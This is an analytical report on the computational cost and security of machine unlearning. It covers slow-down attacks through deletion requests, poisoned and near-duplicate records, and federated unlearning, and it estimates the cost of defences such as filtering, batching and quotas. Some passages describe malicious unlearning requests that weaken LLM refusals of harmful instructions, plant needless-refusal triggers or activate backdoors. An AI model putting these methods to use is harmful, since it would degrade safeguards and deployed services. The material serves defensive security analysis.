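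In simulations with random requests, S3T with 8 orders handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA. On CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process 1,000 deletions, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test chosen deletions.

S3T requires additional training before the model goes into service. The S3T paper estimates that training one order takes about half as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, so eight orders take about as much as four ordinary runs. Storage is less of a problem: for an image model of 1.2 gigabytes, the additions grew from 0.21 to 1.26 gigabytes as the deletion rate rose from 66 to 124.

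The operator has to repeat this training whenever the system runs out of usable versions. With 8 orders instead of one, an attacker who knows the slices needs 8 times as many deletions to force retraining, but the operator then has 8 orders to retrain. Each hostile deletion therefore still causes about the same amount of training. The extra orders would still give the operator more time between interruptions and more time to notice the attack.

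Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that all unlearning systems are vulnerable to malicious requests and that operators need to check whether requests come from legitimate users. They leave the detection of malicious requests to future work. They describe attackers who change the model's behaviour or make it less accurate, but don't discuss deliberate attempts to increase the computation needed for retraining.

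## Large language models: where the cost of a deletion request falls

Marchant and colleagues' attack doesn't carry over directly to large language models (LLMs), because the usual unlearning methods for them have no full retraining step to trigger. The operator of an LLM normally fine-tunes the model for a set number of passes over the forget set (the records to be removed), without calculating an error bound like the one that forces retraining in certified removal.

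Full retraining would be too expensive as a fallback anyway. In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 days on 25,000 Nvidia A100 processors and cost about $78.4 million. That is 54 million processor-hours at about $1.45 each. *FIT to Forget* also rules out sharded training for modern LLMs as too expensive. An attacker who could force retraining would do great damage, but no operator is likely to offer a service that retrains such a model for one deletion.

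### What one request involves

The operator first needs a forget set, and most methods expect the requester to supply the text for it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, point out that such text is hard to check and may include other people's data. Their method, MAGE, requires only a name or a short description from the requester, and the operator then queries the model to find out what it has memorized about that person.

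Each round uses up to 10 queries. The operator keeps the names and events that come up in enough of the answers, then asks about those. This took an average of 88 rounds for real public figures and 14 for fictitious authors, or up to about 880 and 140 queries. The operator then uses the model again to turn the findings into question-and-answer pairs for training. The pairs probably don't need fact-checking, since unlearning worked about equally well whether all or none of them were correct.

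A requester could increase the computation for this step about sixfold by naming a celebrity instead of someone the model barely knows, although the operator can limit the number of rounds.

The next step is fine-tuning. Li and colleagues make three to six passes over the forget set on a consumer graphics card, training only a small set of added weights. Updating the original weights takes more memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *FIT to Forget* reports about 82 gigabytes for gradient ascent, which reverses normal training to make the deleted text less likely. Its method, FIT, needs about 42 gigabytes because it updates only the quarter of the layers most relevant to the request.

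The operator then tests whether the model has forgotten the material and still performs well on everything else. Testing general ability can take far more computation than the fine-tuning. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions. In TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, each author has 20 question-and-answer pairs, so fine-tuning for four passes over one author's pairs means processing only 80 pairs. Even if training on a pair takes three times as much computation as answering a test question, running MMLU takes nearly 60 times as much as the fine-tuning. The gap is smaller for methods that also train on retained records to protect the model's other knowledge.

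Finally, the operator has to load the new weights onto every machine that serves the model. The work this takes depends on the size of the service, not on the request.

Measured times for a whole request are hard to find, so any comparison with full retraining needs an assumption. Suppose that fine-tuning, testing and redeploying a model like GPT-4 takes 1,000 processor-hours. At $1.45 an hour, each request costs $1,450, and an attacker would need about 54,000 requests to make the operator spend as much as it would on one retraining. But 100 fake accounts with one request each would cost the operator $145,000 if it handled every request separately.

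### When the text of a request affects the cost

When the number of passes is fixed, fine-tuning time depends on the amount of text in the forget set, not its content. But extra steps around the fine-tuning can make the total time depend on content too.

FIT has a step of this kind. Repeatedly removing similar text damages the model, so the operator divides each new request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests. If a chunk looks similar to an earlier one, the operator measures the model's loss on the whole request with and without that chunk. A large difference means the chunk contains something new, such as another person's name in a familiar sentence, so the operator keeps it in the forget set.

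Suppose a request has 100 chunks and all of them resemble earlier ones. The operator has to calculate the loss 101 times, each time over about 100 chunks, so the model processes about 10,000 chunks before any training starts. Doubling the length of the request quadruples this work, the same kind of growth that Crosby and Wallach exploited in hash tables. If no chunk resembles an earlier one, the operator skips the test. An attacker could trigger it by copying the wording of common requests and changing the personal details. Nobody seems to have tested such an attack, but limiting the length of each request would contain the problem.

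### Damage from long sequences of requests

Repeated fine-tuning can degrade a model's performance. *FIT to Forget* measures this by deleting 300 of 600 synthetic records, one at a time. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of scores compare the model's performance on the retained records with that of a model fine-tuned without the deleted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

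| Method | Match after 60 requests | Match after 300 requests | MMLU after 300 | GSM8K after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the deleted records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 24.4% | 0% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

NPO is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent, and ALKN is a method designed for repeated requests. Gradient ascent ruined the model, leaving its MMLU score at about the level of random guessing among four options. On the larger Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent still scored 0.68 after 60 requests but fell to zero by the 180th. FIT did much better, but its match with the retrained model also weakened as requests accumulated.

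The damage from deletion depends on how much is deleted and on whether the deletions are made one after another. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, which introduced ALKN, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared sequential deletions with the same deletions made independently. For a similar degree of forgetting, the sequential deletions did more damage, and the gap widened as the sequence went on. They also showed mathematically that one deletion can make a later, related deletion change the model's weights more. Similar requests could therefore do more harm than the same number of unrelated ones.

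Protecting the model's retained knowledge can also weaken the forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive requests to delete news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth. Adding a training term that separates deleted from retained material limited that drop to 3.0%, but the forgetting score fell by 28.1% instead of rising. When the added term was given less weight, the score for retained knowledge fell by 87.2%, so a poorly weighted term can be worse than no protection.

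Some sequences of deletion requests do little harm. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a method called DareU deleted 400 TOFU records in five rounds of 80. Its results on the deleted records stayed close to those of retraining, and it still performed reasonably on the rest. Five rounds is a short test, though, compared with 300 requests.

### The cost of repairs

If the tests show damage, the operator has to repair the model with more training. The operator's quality checks can therefore trigger extra training even though the unlearning method itself has no such trigger. This lets a requester who damages the model on purpose indirectly increase the amount of computing the operator has to do.

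*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* shows that the effect of a deletion request depends on which entities it names. The attacker asks to delete permitted entities that the model represents much like a target, without naming the target itself. Across 12 tests, these requests lowered the score for correct answers about the targets by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.052 for random requests of the same size.

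The paper's repair method is a second training run that restores the damaged knowledge while trying to keep the requested deletions in place. It only partly succeeds. In one test on general facts, the targets' score recovered from 0.485 to 0.740, but the score for the entities the operator was supposed to delete also rose, from 0.294 to 0.585. The operator might then have to delete them again.

Finding the damage also takes work, because before unlearning, the operator compares the entities in the deletion request with every entity on a protected list. This takes longer as the list grows. Each deletion also changes the model, so the operator would probably have to recalculate the protected entities' representations each time. Testing the model's answers after unlearning is less reliable. Even with three kinds of question about each entity, these tests missed 5% to 18% of the targets that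 the comparison had marked as vulnerable.

Testing less often saves computation overall but makes repairs take more of it. Suppose fine-tuning takes one unit of computation per request and a full set of tests takes five. Testing after every request takes six units per request, while testing after every 50 takes 1.1. If one of the 50 requests damaged the model, the operator can restore the last good copy, repeat the other 49 and test again. That takes 54 units, so a single hostile request roughly doubles the computation for the batch, not counting the work of finding that request. The average is then about 2.2 units per request, still well below the six needed to test after every request.

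### Filters, prompts and adapters

An operator can avoid repeated fine-tuning by leaving the model's weights unchanged and blocking questions about the deleted material. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this with written rules. For each deletion request, the operator groups similar records into clusters and has an LLM write one rule per cluster describing what to refuse. The operator stores each rule with its cluster's centroid, a list of numbers representing the average meaning of the cluster's text, and can then discard the records.

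When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a similar list of numbers and finds the nearest centroid. If that centroid is far away, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the LLM reads the three nearest rules and determines whether any applies. In a test on one model, this check took an average of 45 milliseconds for MMLU questions and 116 to 204 milliseconds for questions about hazardous topics.

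The LLM reads the same number of rules however many requests the operator accepts. A simpler filter, which Pan and Wang use for comparison, lists every deleted person's name in the prompt, so the LLM reads a longer list with each new request. The next table compares the two, assuming that each request covers five people and that a name takes five tokens (the pieces of text that an LLM processes). The figure of 20 rules per request comes from Pan and Wang's test, in which 20 requests produced 400 rules.

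| Requests accepted | Name list: tokens read per query | ICCU: centroids compared per query | ICCU: most rules read per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 500 | 400 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 3 |

Comparing a question with the centroids takes longer as their number grows, but each comparison takes very little computation. If a centroid has 1,024 numbers, comparing a question with 2 million centroids takes about 2 billion multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion to process one token. The centroids would take up about 8 gigabytes, so storage is manageable too.

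The weak point is the distance at which the system sends a question to the LLM. For each deletion request, the operator calculates the distance that would catch 95% of its records, then uses the largest such distance for all questions. A request with widely scattered records could raise this distance, and later requests would never lower it, so more of the ordinary questions would go through the slower check.

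Pan and Wang's test without the distance check shows the worst case. Checking each MMLU question took 139 milliseconds instead of 45, and the system wrongly refused 27.4% of the questions instead of 3.1%. For a service with a million such questions a day, checking would take about 39 hours of processing a day instead of 12.5. A smaller increase in the distance would mainly add time, since the refusal rate stayed fairly flat over a range of settings. In their sequence of 20 ordinary requests, wrongful refusals stayed between 2% and 5%. An operator could prevent the attack by setting a separate distance for each request.

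Adapters, which are small sets of added weights, also leave the original weights unchanged. *FIT to Forget* tests one such method, O³, which trains adapters for deletion and uses a detector to recognise questions about deleted material. Training took about 22 gigabytes of memory, the least of the ten methods compared, but the detector adds work to every query. If the operator keeps a separate adapter for each deletion request, storage grows with the number of requests, although a query needs only the adapters that match it.

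With filters and adapters, the information that was supposed to be deleted remains in the original weights. A detector error can reveal it, and an operator who publishes the weights can't rely on a filter.

### Malicious requests against language models

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack that makes a reasoning model justify wrong answers, and a variant that weakens the reasoning while keeping the answers correct. Song and colleagues show that malicious unlearning requests can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful instructions.

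An attack can have the opposite effect and make the model unhelpful. Li and colleagues cite work in which attackers link common, harmless words to the behaviour that unlearning teaches. Ordinary questions containing those words can then trigger that behaviour, such as a needless refusal. These attacks are designed to harm the model's behaviour, not to increase computing costs, but an operator who notices the harm may have to pay for repairs.

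A search of research preprints found no attack from 2025 or 2026 designed to increase the computation needed for unlearning in language models. The search didn't cover news reports or the wider web, so it may have missed such an attack, and language models could be vulnerable even if none has been reported. The closest match was the burst of deletion requests in *FIT to Forget*, which is meant to make the model useless rather than to increase the computation needed to maintain it.

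## Checking deletion requests and training records before acting on them

Before starting a deletion, an operator can check who is asking, whether the record was in the training set, and how much its removal would change the model. Each check stops some attackers, but an attacker trying to slow down unlearning can pass most of them.

### Identity and membership

Proof of identity stops strangers from deleting other people's records. Without it, anyone could request the deletion of any record in the training set, like the simulated attacker in Brophy and Lowd's random forest tests. A 2023 survey, also titled *Machine Unlearning*, lists proof of data ownership among the steps that the right to be forgotten requires beyond unlearning. Identity checks also make fake accounts harder to open, but they don't stop slow-down attackers who contribute poisoned records under their own names, because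 those attackers own the records they ask to delete.

A membership check tests whether the record was in the training set. Many unlearning algorithms run on whatever data the requester supplies, on the assumption that the model was trained on it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They used gradient ascent to make image classifiers unlearn 10 to 100 slightly altered training images. To choose the alterations, the attacker simulates the unlearning update, works out how each pixel affects the updated model's errors on the remaining data, and changes the pixels to increase those errors.

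In the worst cases, accuracy on new images fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Ordinary requests of the same size left it at about 87 to 88% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who couldn't see the model's weights still cut accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%. However, that version assumes the attacker can try out a deletion and measure the resulting errors roughly 2,000 times in a typical run, which a real service is unlikely to allow. When the researchers instead prepared the images on a substitute model, accuracy on the remaining data fell by 48 percentage points on average with ten images and by less than four points with 100.

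This attack harms accuracy, but repairing the model also takes computation.

Huang and colleagues tested six ways to detect the altered images. Four were image hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. The fifth, LPIPS, uses a neural network to measure how alike two images look, and the sixth compares pixels directly. Honest users may have only a recompressed copy of their photo, so each method tolerates small differences and rejects an image only if its distance from the stored original exceeds a threshold.

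The researchers scored each method by the chance that it rates a random hostile image as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Most scores were above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely. When the attacker limited the size of the changes, scores often fell well below 0.5, because the hostile images were closer to the originals than the honest recompressed copies were. LPIPS, which was highly effective against unlimited changes, was the weakest method against limited ones.

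### Why matching doesn't stop the slow-down attack

An operator who has kept the training images can find the stored image closest to the uploaded one and unlearn that stored image, so an altered upload never reaches the unlearning algorithm. Matching by record number or by cryptographic hash (a code that changes completely if a single pixel changes) also keeps altered images out, but a hash would reject an honest user's recompressed copy too.

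Even if a system matches deletion requests to training records, an attacker can still choose which genuine images to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set. The worst set raised the error rate on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

No form of matching stops the slow-down attack, because the attacker makes small alterations to the image before training. The altered image is the training record, so the deletion request matches it exactly. In the experiments by Marchant and colleagues, every deletion request was for a record in the training set, so a perfect membership check would not have changed the results.

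### Services that don't hold the training data

A cloud service may have no training records to check deletion requests against. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who trains a model and hands it to a cloud provider to run. The provider has test data but no training data, partly because storing people's records would make it harder to comply with privacy law. Users who want their data removed upload it, and the provider applies an unlearning method agreed with the developer.

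The provider can only inspect what users upload, for example by checking whether an image looks normal and whether its label agrees with the model's prediction. Hu and colleagues designed their attack to pass both checks. The attacker blends content from a different task into the images, or moves them closer to the boundary between two classes, so that the model forgets more than it should. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model.

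The developer could give the provider a cryptographic hash of each training record. The provider could then reject altered uploads without storing anyone's photos. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a million records take up 32 megabytes. However, honest users would need an exact copy of the file they originally contributed.

Hu and colleagues say that earlier attacks on unlearning, including the slow-down attack, don't apply in this setting because they require more knowledge than users have. Marchant and colleagues' grey-box results weaken that argument, because their attack worked about as well without access to the model or the operator's data. A better reason is that certified removal needs the remaining records to calculate its update, so a provider without them can't use it. Such a provider can't retrain the model either, so if an attack damages the model beyond repair, the developer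 has to retrain it and send the provider a new copy.

### Near-copies of other people's records

An attacker can also contribute copies of someone else's records and later ask the operator to delete the copies. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack, which is mainly meant to embarrass the operator. The originals are still in the training set, so the model still behaves as if it had been trained on the "deleted" data, and the attacker can accuse the operator of not deleting it.

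Operators can easily find exact copies, so Ye and colleagues trained a neural network to make near-copies. It changes an image's pixels as much as possible while preserving the features that a classifier extracts from the image. The operator's duplicate detector also compared features, using a different network, but it found only about half of the near-copies in one set of tests.

The next table shows results for deleting 600 CIFAR-10 images. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the model's weights, and relabelling trains the model on the deleted images with random wrong labels. For these two methods, the table shows results for near-copies with the duplicate detector in use.

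| Method | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on deleted images |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68.1% | 85.8% |
| Full retraining | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| Fisher forgetting | 68.2% | 86.3% |
| Relabelling | 12.5% | 11.5% |

After a successful deletion, the model should do about as well on the deleted images as on new ones. Fisher forgetting had almost no effect, and relabelling ruined the model. After full retraining, the model was still over four points more accurate on the deleted images than on new ones, which Ye and colleagues describe as a failure of the gold standard. This seems too harsh, because retraining did remove the requested records, and the information still in the model comes from the originals, which nobody asked to delete.

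One remedy is to find the originals and delete them too. With a perfect duplicate detector, retraining then brought accuracy on the deleted images down to 69.5%, close to the 67.7% for new images. But this lets an attacker erase other people's contributions by copying them and requesting deletion of the copies. It can also increase retraining, because with 20 shards a copy and its original are in different shards about 95% of the time, and the operator then has to retrain two sub-models instead of one.

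Ye and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and how complete the deletion was, not how much computation it took. For certified removal, near-copies would probably reduce the computation needed, because the original stays in the training data and keeps the model's weights from changing much when the copy is deleted.

The federated version of the attack is more worrying in terms of computation. A malicious participant sends back near-copies of the shared model as its own updates, then asks to have them removed. On MNIST, unlearning by gradient ascent cut accuracy from 98.2% to 43.1% even with duplicate detection, while full retraining kept it at 97.8%. An operator who accepts such a request may therefore have to retrain to get a working model back. Ye and colleagues note that retraining is often impractical with many participants.

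### Filtering records before training

Since matching can't stop poisoned records, an operator might try to keep them out of the training set. Marchant and colleagues suggest two kinds of filter but test neither. One is an anomaly detector, which looks for records that differ from the rest. They doubt it would work well, because small changes to genuine records are known to be hard to detect.

An influence filter discards records that have an unusually large effect on the model. Marchant and colleagues object that some clean records naturally have a large influence, as oddly shaped digits did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

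An influence filter could still limit the damage. In the earlier worked example, the operator retrains when the error bound passes 2.28. Without a filter, poisoned records that add 0.25 each force retraining at the tenth deletion. Suppose the operator discards every record whose deletion would add more than 0.1, four times the ordinary amount. An attacker can still contribute records just under that limit, but needs 23 deletions to force retraining.

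Most of the records this filter discards would be honest. Suppose a million records include 500 poisoned ones, and the filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and 1% of the honest ones. It discards 450 poisoned records and 9,995 honest ones, so about 96% of the discarded records are honest. Those honest records are also likely to be the unusual cases most needed to train the model.

The operator also has to train a model to measure each record's influence, then train again without the discarded records. A poisoned record that passes the filter at the start may exceed the limit later, because its influence can grow as the operator deletes similar records.

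### Flagging costly requests

An operator can also check a record's influence when a request to delete it arrives. In certified removal this takes almost no extra computation, because the fast update already shows how far the deletion would move the model's weights. But by then the model has been trained on the record, so the operator can no longer discard it and can only hold the request for review. Whether the operator may then refuse the request is a legal question.

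Suppose the company with 10,000 deletion requests a year uses a filter that flags 90% of hostile requests and 5% of honest ones. The table shows how the filter's results depend on the number of hostile requests.

| Hostile requests, of 10,000 | Hostile requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Honest share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |

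With 100 hostile requests, five out of six flagged users are honest. A filter that flagged only 1% of honest requests and still caught 90 attackers would also flag 99 honest users. Few filters are likely to be that accurate against attackers who know about them.

Reviewing the flagged requests could cost more than the attack. If each of the 585 takes 15 minutes, the review takes about 146 hours and costs about $5,850 at $40 an hour. In the earlier example, each hostile request triggered 1,000 minutes of retraining, so stopping 90 of them saves 1,500 hours of machine time, or $2,250 at $1.50 an hour. Review would make more sense for a larger model that needs many machines to retrain, but only if the operator can do something about the hostile requests that reviewers find.

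A record tends to have a large influence when the model gets it wrong, so the honest users whom the model serves worst would be the most likely to fall in the 5% who are flagged and have to wait for their data to be deleted.

### Requests that contain only genuine records

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* argues that screening requests can't solve the problem, because a filter has nothing abnormal to find in a request that contains only unaltered records. The paper also argues that no defence can fully prevent such an attack.

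The researchers offer this as an opinion and don't prove it. In their experiments, the attacker poisoned about 5% of the training data, then requested deletion of clean records. On CIFAR-10, the hidden trigger worked 28.3% of the time before unlearning and 92.7% of the time after unlearning with Fisher forgetting. The researchers tested three defences, all of which act on the training data or the trained model. The most effective one reduced the trigger's success rate after unlearning to between 57% and 71%, depending on the dataset. These results show that the attack is hard to stop at the training stage, but the researchers didn't test any filter on the deletion requests.

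Their argument seems right about single requests, and it also applies to attacks that increase computation. If someone deletes genuine records that take a lot of computation to remove, each request looks normal. But an operator can look for patterns across requests. In the worst-of-1000 test on random forests, every deleted record was roughly among the 0.1% that take the most computation to remove. An honest user has about a one in 1,000 chance of deleting such a record, and about a one in a million chance of doing so twice in a row if the two records are unrelated. An operator who logs how much computation each deletion takes might therefore notice this attacker after a few requests.

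The attacker could avoid detection by using a separate account for each record. Mixing in deletions that need little computation would also help hide the pattern, but would reduce the average damage per request. The test has false alarms too, because one person's records often resemble each other and may all take a lot of computation to delete. It also can't detect someone who deletes all their records, since they aren't choosing which ones to delete.

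### What the checks themselves cost

Checks take computation too, and attackers can deliberately increase it. Huang and colleagues report running times for their attack but not for the checks. The next table therefore gives estimates of the checks' computation for 1.28 million images, the size of ImageNet, at a common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Check | Storage | Work for each uploaded image |
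|---|---|---|
| Exact match by cryptographic hash | 41 megabytes | One hash and one lookup |
| Similar match by 64-bit image hash | 10 megabytes | One hash and 1.28 million short comparisons |
| Closest match by pixels | 193 gigabytes | 193 billion subtractions |

The closest-match search protects best against altered uploads, but it is also the easiest check to overload. If the images are on a disk that reads 2 gigabytes a second, one search through all of them takes about 97 seconds. Among the fast updates that Guo and colleagues timed for a linear model on existing features, the slowest took 0.48 seconds, so the check could take about 200 times as long as the deletion. An attacker wouldn't need to have contributed any training data, because searching for an image that matches nothing takes just as long.

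The operator can avoid most of this work by confirming the requester's identity and then searching only that person's records. An account with 60 photos needs 60 comparisons instead of 1.28 million. This requires the operator to record who contributed each image, which may be impossible for data collected from the open web. In that case, the operator can search for many uploads in a single pass through the images, or build an index that narrows the candidates.

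Identity checks are harder to speed up if staff have to examine documents. Checking 1,000 requests with forged documents at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of staff time, even if the operator rejected them all.

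## Limiting what unlearning can cost: batches, rate limits and fixed budgets

An operator who can't tell attackers from honest users can still limit the computation that deletion requests cause. The simplest way is batching, in which the operator collects requests and retrains the model at most once per period on the records that remain. One retraining then covers all the collected requests, however many there are. Batching avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with stronger regularisation, but users wait longer for deletion.

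### Retraining once per period

For a small model, batching nearly solves the problem. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) reports that retraining an image model on CIFAR-10 after each of eight requests took 9,854 seconds, or about 20 minutes per request. At $1.50 an hour, each retraining costs about 51 cents. If the operator retrained after every request, an attacker who sent 10,000 requests would add about $5,100 to the bill. Retraining every night instead would cost $187 a year, however many requests arrived.

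Batching limits the number of retrainings, but for a model like GPT-4 even one may be impractical. The next table uses an estimate cited by Song and colleagues, $78.4 million and 90 days for one training run. A request that arrives just after a batch closes waits the longest, for a full batch period plus the retraining time.

| Schedule | Small image model: cost per year | Longest wait | GPT-4: cost per year | Longest wait |
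|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | $187 | 1 day | $28.6 billion | 3 months |
| Monthly | $6 | 1 month | $941 million | 4 months |
| Yearly | $0.51 | 1 year | $78.4 million | 15 months |

An operator with $1 million a year for deletions could retrain GPT-4 once every 78 years. No retraining schedule makes both the cost and the wait acceptable, and statutory deadlines may rule out the longer waits.

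The company in the first example, whose model takes 1,000 minutes to retrain, is between these extremes. Retraining once a month would take 12,000 minutes a year, which is less than the 120,000 minutes it uses for unlearning under attack and the 20,000 it uses when nobody attacks. If its users can wait a month, it doesn't need an unlearning method. If it promises deletion within about a week, it would have to retrain weekly. That would take 52,000 minutes a year, more than unlearning takes without an attack but less than it takes with one.

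Operators should therefore compare a fast method with one retraining that covers all the pooled requests, which is a harder test than comparing it with a separate retraining for each request. In the CIFAR-10 timings, the fast method handled all eight requests in 461 seconds, while a single retraining took 20 minutes. A variant that first trains extra "shadow" models took longer than eight retrainings.

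Pooling deletion requests doesn't seem to make the results worse. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) compared deleting data all at once with deleting it in five steps, using models that estimate the answers to database queries. The errors hardly differed in several tests, and in one test two of the methods did better with a single deletion.

Batching also limits how far requesters can react to the model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, compare a service that updates its model after every request with a company that releases a trial version and pools all requests before publishing the weights. The service's users can still request deletion if a later version repeats their personal information, but the company's published model may reveal data that the trial version didn't, when it is too late to object. Pooling also makes a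 hostile requester choose a whole batch of deletions before seeing the effect of any. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that in some settings this lowers the damage a requester can do, though they measure damage to accuracy and don't examine the computation required.

### Fast updates between scheduled retrainings

An operator can still delete most users' data promptly by running fast updates as requests arrive and postponing only the requests that need retraining. With monthly retraining and 10,000 requests a year, the operator would use at most 22,000 minutes a year (10,000 for fast updates and 12,000 for retraining), even under attack.

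The attacker can still cause delays. In the earlier certified removal example, nine poisoned records use up nearly all of the error budget, leaving room for only one ordinary deletion. If the attacker sends those nine requests on the first day of the month, nearly everyone else has to wait until month's end. The operator's bill stays within its limit, but honest users don't get their data deleted as promptly as they were promised.

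Switching off the affected parts of the model, as S3T does, avoids this wait but can eventually stop the whole service. In a test by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, SISA had no working model left after about 40 requests.

The order in which an operator handles a batch also affects how long users wait. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) examines how the order changes the final model and mentions Smith's rule, a classical scheduling result from 1956. For equally urgent jobs, doing the shortest first minimises the average wait. Suppose ten requests are waiting, and one needs 1,000 minutes of retraining while the other nine need a minute each. Those nine users wait more than 16 hours if the long job goes first, but nine minutes at most if it goes last. The operator would also need to set a maximum wait, since honest users with unusual records would otherwise keep going to the back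 of the queue.

### Federated learning: triggering unlearning by getting caught

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the shared model to its clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into the next version.

Unlearning in such a system may start without a deletion request. In *FedUP*, the server starts unlearning when it detects a malicious client, so an attacker can trigger it by being detected.

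The server first averages the latest models from the honest clients and, separately, those from the malicious ones. It compares the two averages weight by weight, counting differences more heavily for weights that are large in the shared model. It then prunes the honest average by setting the weights that differ most on this measure to zero. The suggested share to prune is about 10% of the weights when clients have similar data and 5% when their data differs. Pruning also removes some of what the honest clients contributed, so they train the model for a few more rounds, called recovery rounds.

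In 30 tests with 5 to 20 clients, recovery took one to four rounds, while retraining took 19 to 75. When the server removed an honest client by mistake, recovery took two to five rounds. *FedUP* also proposes an upper limit on recovery rounds, equal to the rounds needed for full retraining times the share of weights pruned, rounded up. The paper reports that this limit held in every case, but in one of its results, with 75 rounds for retraining and 3% of weights pruned, the limit is three rounds and recovery took four.

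An attacker with several clients could let the server catch them one at a time, so that the server keeps pruning the model before the model has recovered. To prevent this, the server waits at least T training rounds between unlearning operations, and the paper suggests T = 10. If the server detects more malicious clients during the wait, it removes their influence in one operation.

The paper argues for this limit but doesn't test it against a denial-of-service attack, since none of its experiments trigger unlearning repeatedly. Its proof that the method resists such attacks only cites the limit.

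Under this limit, the server can start at most N/T + 1 operations over N rounds. If each one needs r recovery rounds, recovery takes at most r(N/T + 1) rounds in total, which over a long run is at most about r/T of all rounds.

| Recovery rounds per operation (r) | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

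With the suggested T = 10, an attacker could therefore keep the model in recovery for up to half the time. This assumes the model recovers as quickly from its tenth pruning as from its first, which may be too optimistic.

The attacker also loses a client each time. The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, so with 20 clients the attacker has at most nine and can trigger at most nine operations, or 36 recovery rounds at four rounds each. In a system that anyone can join, the attacker could keep replacing the lost clients, and only the limit would restrict the attack.

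Under this limit, a detected client's influence can stay in the model for up to T rounds. In the backdoor tests, the model gave the attackers' intended answer on 73% to 93% of their malicious data before unlearning and on 2% to 5% afterwards. An attacker could deliberately let the server detect one client, which starts the wait, then use the others to plant a backdoor that the server can't prune for almost T rounds. The server could exclude those clients as soon as it detects them, saving their last models for the later comparison. But when the researchers excluded malicious clients without pruning, ten more rounds of training didn't fully remove their influence.

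Clients that the server hasn't detected can also interfere with the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes clients that send crafted updates during unlearning to keep the model poisoned.

Pooling requests is particularly useful in federated systems, because much of the time is spent coordinating clients. In a test with 100 clients, *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) found that deleting a large chunk of data took about 45 seconds, of which the clients spent only about 6 seconds computing. If 200 separate requests each took that long, the server would need two and a half hours to process them one at a time, but could handle them together in less than a minute.

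### Quotas for each user

An operator can also limit how many deletion requests each user may make. This stops one account from sending thousands, but an attacker can get around the limit with fake accounts. If each account may make one request a year, the 100 hostile requests in the first example need 100 accounts. Each request forces 1,000 minutes of retraining, which costs the company $25 at $1.50 an hour. If an account costs less than $25 to open and keep until the company trains on its data, the attacker spends less than the company loses.

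A limit on total requests per day holds however many accounts an attacker has, but the attacker can still fill the queue. Suppose the company handles 50 requests a day and receives about 27 from honest users. If an attacker sends 1,000 at once, the next honest user waits 20 days, and the backlog takes about 44 days to clear. Taking one request from each account in turn would fix this if all 1,000 came from one account, but would do little if each came from a different account.

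A sudden rise in requests can also come from honest users. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw their novels from a language model's training data. A quota for each user wouldn't reduce that surge, but batching would handle it in one retraining.

Quotas should limit the number of requests but not the number of records in each request. If a user has to spread their records over several requests, the privacy guarantee may fail, as it can whenever the operator certifies related requests separately. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* measured this for an artificial worst-case user, whose data was 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. Splitting the deletion into eight requests raised the leak from within the certified limit to about three times that limit. For a typical user, the leak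 stayed within the limit even after splitting. Related records spread across fake accounts could also break the guarantee.

Quotas offer little protection against attacks that need few requests. In *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed a federated model's prediction about a chosen person in 80% of attempts with only 0.3% malicious unlearning requests.

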